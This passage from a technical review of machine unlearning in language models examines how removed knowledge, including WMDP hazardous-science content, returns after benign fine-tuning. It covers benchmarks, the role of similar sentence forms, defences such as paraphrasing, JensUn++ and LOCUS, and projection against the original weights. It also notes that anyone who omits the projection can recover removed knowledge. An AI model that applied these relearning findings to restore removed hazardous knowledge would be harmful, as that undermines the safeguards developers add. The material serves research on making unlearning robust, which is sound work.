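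### Does the subject of the new text matter?

Hu and colleagues built BLUR, a benchmark that includes fine-tuning texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten subject. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the closest text was about the character, the next was about wizards and magic in general, and the last was lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. The table gives results after gradient ascent, scored by the share of the original model's answer that reappears in the same order.

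| Forgotten subject | Model | Before fine-tuning | Close text | Loosely related text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Llama-2-7b | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous science (WMDP) | Zephyr-7b-beta | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people (RWKU) | Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that more closely related text restores more forgotten knowledge. The first two rows support this, but the third fits less well, because "loosely related" text about popular car brands restored the answers about famous people almost as well as text about films and celebrities did.

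The score is also hard to interpret. Gradient ascent had left the WMDP model producing broken text, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under the original model) of 229, compared with 1.5 for the original model's own answers. Any training that makes such a model fluent again will probably increase its overlap with the old answers, even if no forgotten fact returns. The close text also sometimes contained answers to the test questions. For example, the Harry Potter passage gives Harry's date of birth, which one of the questions asks for.

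Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) also found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR gives longer texts more updates, because it trains for one pass through each text. They instead gave every text the same number of steps, between 4 and 30 depending on the subject, and took the best score reached during training. Most of the advantage of closely related text then disappeared. On Harry Potter, even the filler text did about as well.

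### Similar sentences

Yoon and colleagues propose that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They measure similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another, dividing by the length of the longer string, and subtracting the result from 1. Turning "Born in Rome" into "Born in Oslo" takes 4 edits, and each string has 12 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67.

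Their main experiment used TOFU, the questions about invented authors. A Llama-2-7b-chat model that had learned about 200 authors unlearned ten of them, and the test was whether it could still give their full names. The researchers then fine-tuned it on one of two sets:

- Other questions about the same ten authors, such as where one of them was born or which prizes another had won. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23.
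- Questions asking for the full names of different authors, all from the retained data. The average similarity was 0.45.

The table shows how often the exact forgotten name appeared in the answer.

| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned model, same authors | Unlearned model, same type of question | Retrained reference, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
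| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The reference never produced a forgotten name, so the names that returned must have come from memory that unlearning did not remove. The first set is a surprisingly strong comparison because no names returned even though its questions and answers contain them. There were only ten forgotten authors, so the fall from 80% to 70% is probably a difference of about one name and means little.

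This also matters for recovery training, because the second set is part of the retained data. A developer who trained on all of that data after unlearning would include these questions.

The pattern also held for knowledge that a model had learned in its original training. After Llama-2-7b unlearned Harry Potter, the researchers tested it on ten short trivia questions. Fine-tuning on a passage that at least partly answered five of them had little effect. Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about other stories, such as "What is Gandalf's signature spell?", restored much of the lost performance and sometimes raised it above its original level.

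#### Why the form of a sentence matters

The answers in TOFU begin with standard wording, "The full name of the author born in ... is", followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on the two parts separately and found that unlearning suppressed the standard wording much more than the name. When they supplied the opening words, the unlearned model completed them with the correct name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on similar sentences therefore only has to restore the wording for the model to produce the name again.

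To prevent this, they paraphrase the questions in the forget data before unlearning, so that no single pattern accounts for most of the change. GPT-4o rewrote the questions in varied forms, which reduced their similarity to the fine-tuning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, fine-tuning no longer brought the names back. The model also forgot sooner, which damaged it less. Its average score on the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original questions. Paraphrases from the much smaller Llama-3-8B worked nearly as well.

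The test may have become easier because the fine-tuning questions no longer resembled the forget data, but supplying the opening words did not bring the names back either. The success rate fell to 30% after 25 steps of unlearning and to zero after that, which suggests that the model had lost the names as well as the wording. Paraphrasing takes little effort and needs no change to the training method, so it is worth doing before any unlearning of text.

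### Methods with less or slower return

Training a model to refuse questions about the forgotten subject seems especially fragile. Yoon and colleagues found that models trained this way on TOFU soon stopped giving the names, but recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of fine-tuning. A more elaborate form of refusal training has done much better.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces JensUn++, which trains a model to answer questions about forgotten data with a fixed sentence, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." For questions about retained data, JensUn++ uses an anchor term, as SCRUB does, to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original model's.

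JensUn++ also addresses the weakness that Yoon and colleagues exposed by supplying the opening words of an answer. In half of the training examples, the refusal begins immediately, and in the rest it begins after the first i tokens (words or pieces of words) of the true answer, with a probability proportional to 1/i. For a three-token answer, the refusal starts after one token in 27% of all examples, after two in 14% and after three in 9%. The model learns to refuse even when part of the answer is already there. When these partial answers were left out of training, a model meant to forget the Challenger disaster still gave 48% of the facts before any further training, compared with none for the full method.

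The researchers removed 100 facts about the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They then trained each model for ten epochs on the retained questions. This test is the closest to recovery training of the language model tests described here. Each cell gives the share of facts known before and after that training. A fact counts as known if the model states it in response to any of many differently worded questions.

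| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3-3B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 95% | 88% | 89% |
| GradDiff | 38% → 62% | 36% → 53% | 53% → 57% |
| NPO | 35% → 51% | 62% → 54% | 43% → 39% |
| JensUn (earlier version) | 8% → 18% | 20% → 45% | 4% → 20% |
| JensUn++ | 8% → 11% | 0% → 23% | 10% → 12% |

JensUn++ had the lowest final figure on all three models. On Llama and Qwen, its figure rose by two or three facts out of 100, which is too small to interpret given that NPO's figure fell by eight on Ministral. On Ministral, JensUn++ rose from 0 to 23, which is a real failure.

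This was also a harder test than a normal repair, because most of the training taught the models new facts instead of restoring lost ones. The original models answered only 44% to 49% of the retained training questions correctly, and the further training raised this above 90% for every method. Some of the 23 facts may have become answerable by inference, and there is no retrained reference model to check this against.

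Part of the resistance seems to depend on the wording of the refusal. In a separate test on the Challenger facts, the model revealed 16% of them after further training, but 48% when the refusal lacked its first word, "Unfortunately,". A single word seems more likely to affect how well the refusal hides the remaining knowledge than how much knowledge is removed from the weights.

Later unlearning can also act as further training, because it changes the weights and usually includes retained data. Peleg and colleagues removed the four subjects from Llama one after another. By the end, none of the facts from the first three subjects had returned, and 12% of the facts about the fourth remained.

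*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) presents LOCUS, a method designed to change as little of the model as possible. LOCUS first finds the components that matter to an ability by swapping their activations between a hazardous question and a matched harmless one. It then removes the directions in those components that separate the two kinds of question, but keeps any part of them that overlaps with general abilities. Finally, it takes further forgetting steps on a small fraction of the weights.

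On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general performance. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Das and Roy then trained the unlearned models on the forgotten subject, starting from about 40% accuracy. The LOCUS models recovered more slowly than the others, which Das and Roy call "delayed rather than prevented recovery". This result does not show what harmless fine-tuning would do. LOCUS might do better there because it leaves less general damage to repair.

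### Do the weights move back?

These results all concern a model's answers, but reverting also requires the weights to move back towards w0, and the evidence on that is indirect. Kodama and colleagues found signs of directed reversal, but in tiny networks that had learned logical formulas. *Distance Is Not Enough* measured how far unlearning had moved language models' weights, and found that this distance did not reliably predict how much knowledge would return.

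Yoon and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss at the unlearned weights, both on the forgotten questions (g_f) and on each fine-tuning set (g_r). Under all three unlearning methods they tried, g_r was much closer to g_f for the similarly worded questions than for the questions about the same authors. As in the two-direction example, a positive g_r · g_f means that training makes the forgotten answers more likely, regardless of whether the weights are moving toward w0.

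For plain gradient ascent, there is a link between the two. Each ascent step adds the forget gradient, multiplied by the learning rate η, to the weights, so after many steps the anchor direction is a = η Σ g_f, with each gradient taken at the weights of its own step. It follows that

g_r · a = η Σ (g_r · g_f).

If the forget gradient keeps roughly the same direction throughout unlearning, a fine-tuning gradient that resembles it at the end also points along the vector a, and training on it moves the weights back towards w0. This is a reason to expect reverting, but not a measurement of it. The forget gradient may change direction substantially during unlearning. The name questions were also a small part of the 200 questions the model unlearned, and it unlearned them with AdamW, whose updates are not plain gradients.

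The explanation based on wording doesn't require the weights to return to w0 either. The model only has to produce the standard sentence again, and a network with billions of weights may have many ways to do that.

A developer who has saved the original, unlearned and fine-tuned models can measure whether fine-tuning moves the model back towards its original weights, w0. The measure is the cosine between the change during fine-tuning and the direction from the unlearned model to w0. Tracking only the distance to w0 could miss the effect. Suppose the unlearned model is 1.5 away from w0, fine-tuning moves it by 1.0, and the cosine is 0.1. The new distance is √(1.5² + 1.0² − 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 × 0.1) ≈ 1.72, so the model ends up further from w0 even though its movement had a component of 0.1 towards it. In a model with three billion weights, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.00002,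 so a cosine of 0.1 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Even a large cosine needs a control, because any training on questions and answers may push the weights in a similar direction. A simple control is to fine-tune the original model, which has no unlearning to undo, on the same data and compare its movement with the same line. If the cosine is similar, the backward component probably has little to do with reverting.

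The more useful experiment would repeat Pan and colleagues' ablation on a language model, by fine-tuning the same unlearned model with and without projection. Their tests, like those of Li and colleagues, used image classifiers. TOFU would suit the experiment well because the authors it describes are fictional, so building a reference model only requires repeating the fine-tuning that taught the model about them. Until such results exist, a developer should treat projection in a language model as an experiment and measure the model's answers to decide whether it worked.

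### What projection would require

Whoever runs the fine-tuning needs w0 and has to apply the projection at every step. A company that fine-tunes its model for customers on its own servers can do both without revealing w0. Once customers have downloaded the weights, they would have to run the projection themselves, and giving them w0 for this would also give them the knowledge that the company removed. Someone who wants that knowledge back can leave the projection out, so the projection protects only against accidental return. For open models such as Llama, the original model is often already public.

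Qwen3-8B has 8.2 billion weights, so a second copy at two bytes per weight takes 16.4 gigabytes. That is much more than a small image classifier needs, but it adds only an eighth to the memory for training all the weights with Adam, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 131 gigabytes. The copy can also stay in ordinary memory and pass through the processor one layer at a time. A first pass adds up each layer's share of the dot product and of |a|², and a second pass subtracts the projection.

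The current weights should be in 32-bit format, which many training set-ups keep anyway. The copy of w0 can stay in 16 bits if the developer stored the original that way. Subtracting one 16-bit copy from another would lose much of a, because 16-bit rounding is coarse compared with the weight updates. Peleg and colleagues unlearned Llama with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and an Adam step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, about 40 times the size of such a step.

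**Low-rank adapters.** Many customers train a LoRA adapter instead of the full weights. The adapter's product starts at zero, so its size is not a distance from w0. If unlearning moved a weight from 1 to 4 and the adapter then adds −1, the adapter has grown but the model has moved closer to the original. For each weight matrix, the anchor term has to combine the change made by unlearning, D, with the adapter's product, BA:

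½|D + BA|².

Its gradients are (D + BA)Aᵀ for B and Bᵀ(D + BA) for A. These gradients, joined into one vector across all the adapters, replace the vector a in the projection. The distance guarantee then holds only approximately, because changing A and B together also adds a small term that the gradients don't include.

If the unlearning itself used an adapter, the developer can store its two thin matrices instead of all of D. But removing that adapter restores w0 exactly, so the developer has to merge it into the weights before releasing the model.

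Adapters may also bring knowledge back faster. Yoon and colleagues unlearned models by changing all the weights, then found that the models recovered faster with LoRA fine-tuning than with full fine-tuning. But the learning rate was 50 times higher for LoRA, so the comparison doesn't show that the adapter itself caused the difference. Higher learning rates are common with adapters, and tests of unlearned models should include a realistic rate.

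Changing the step after projection can leave it no longer perpendicular to the direction it should avoid, as the earlier example with Adam showed. LOCUS has this problem in its forgetting steps, where it projects gradients away from directions that matter to general abilities and then blocks changes to most of the weights. Suppose the direction to avoid is (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, 1). Projection gives (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). If the method then allows only the first weight to change, the step becomes (1, 0), which is not. Das and Roy acknowledge this and measure how much of the unwanted direction returns.

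The fix for a projection against w0 is to set the blocked entries to zero in both the step and a, then project the masked step against the masked a. The resulting step changes only the permitted weights and is still perpendicular to the full a.
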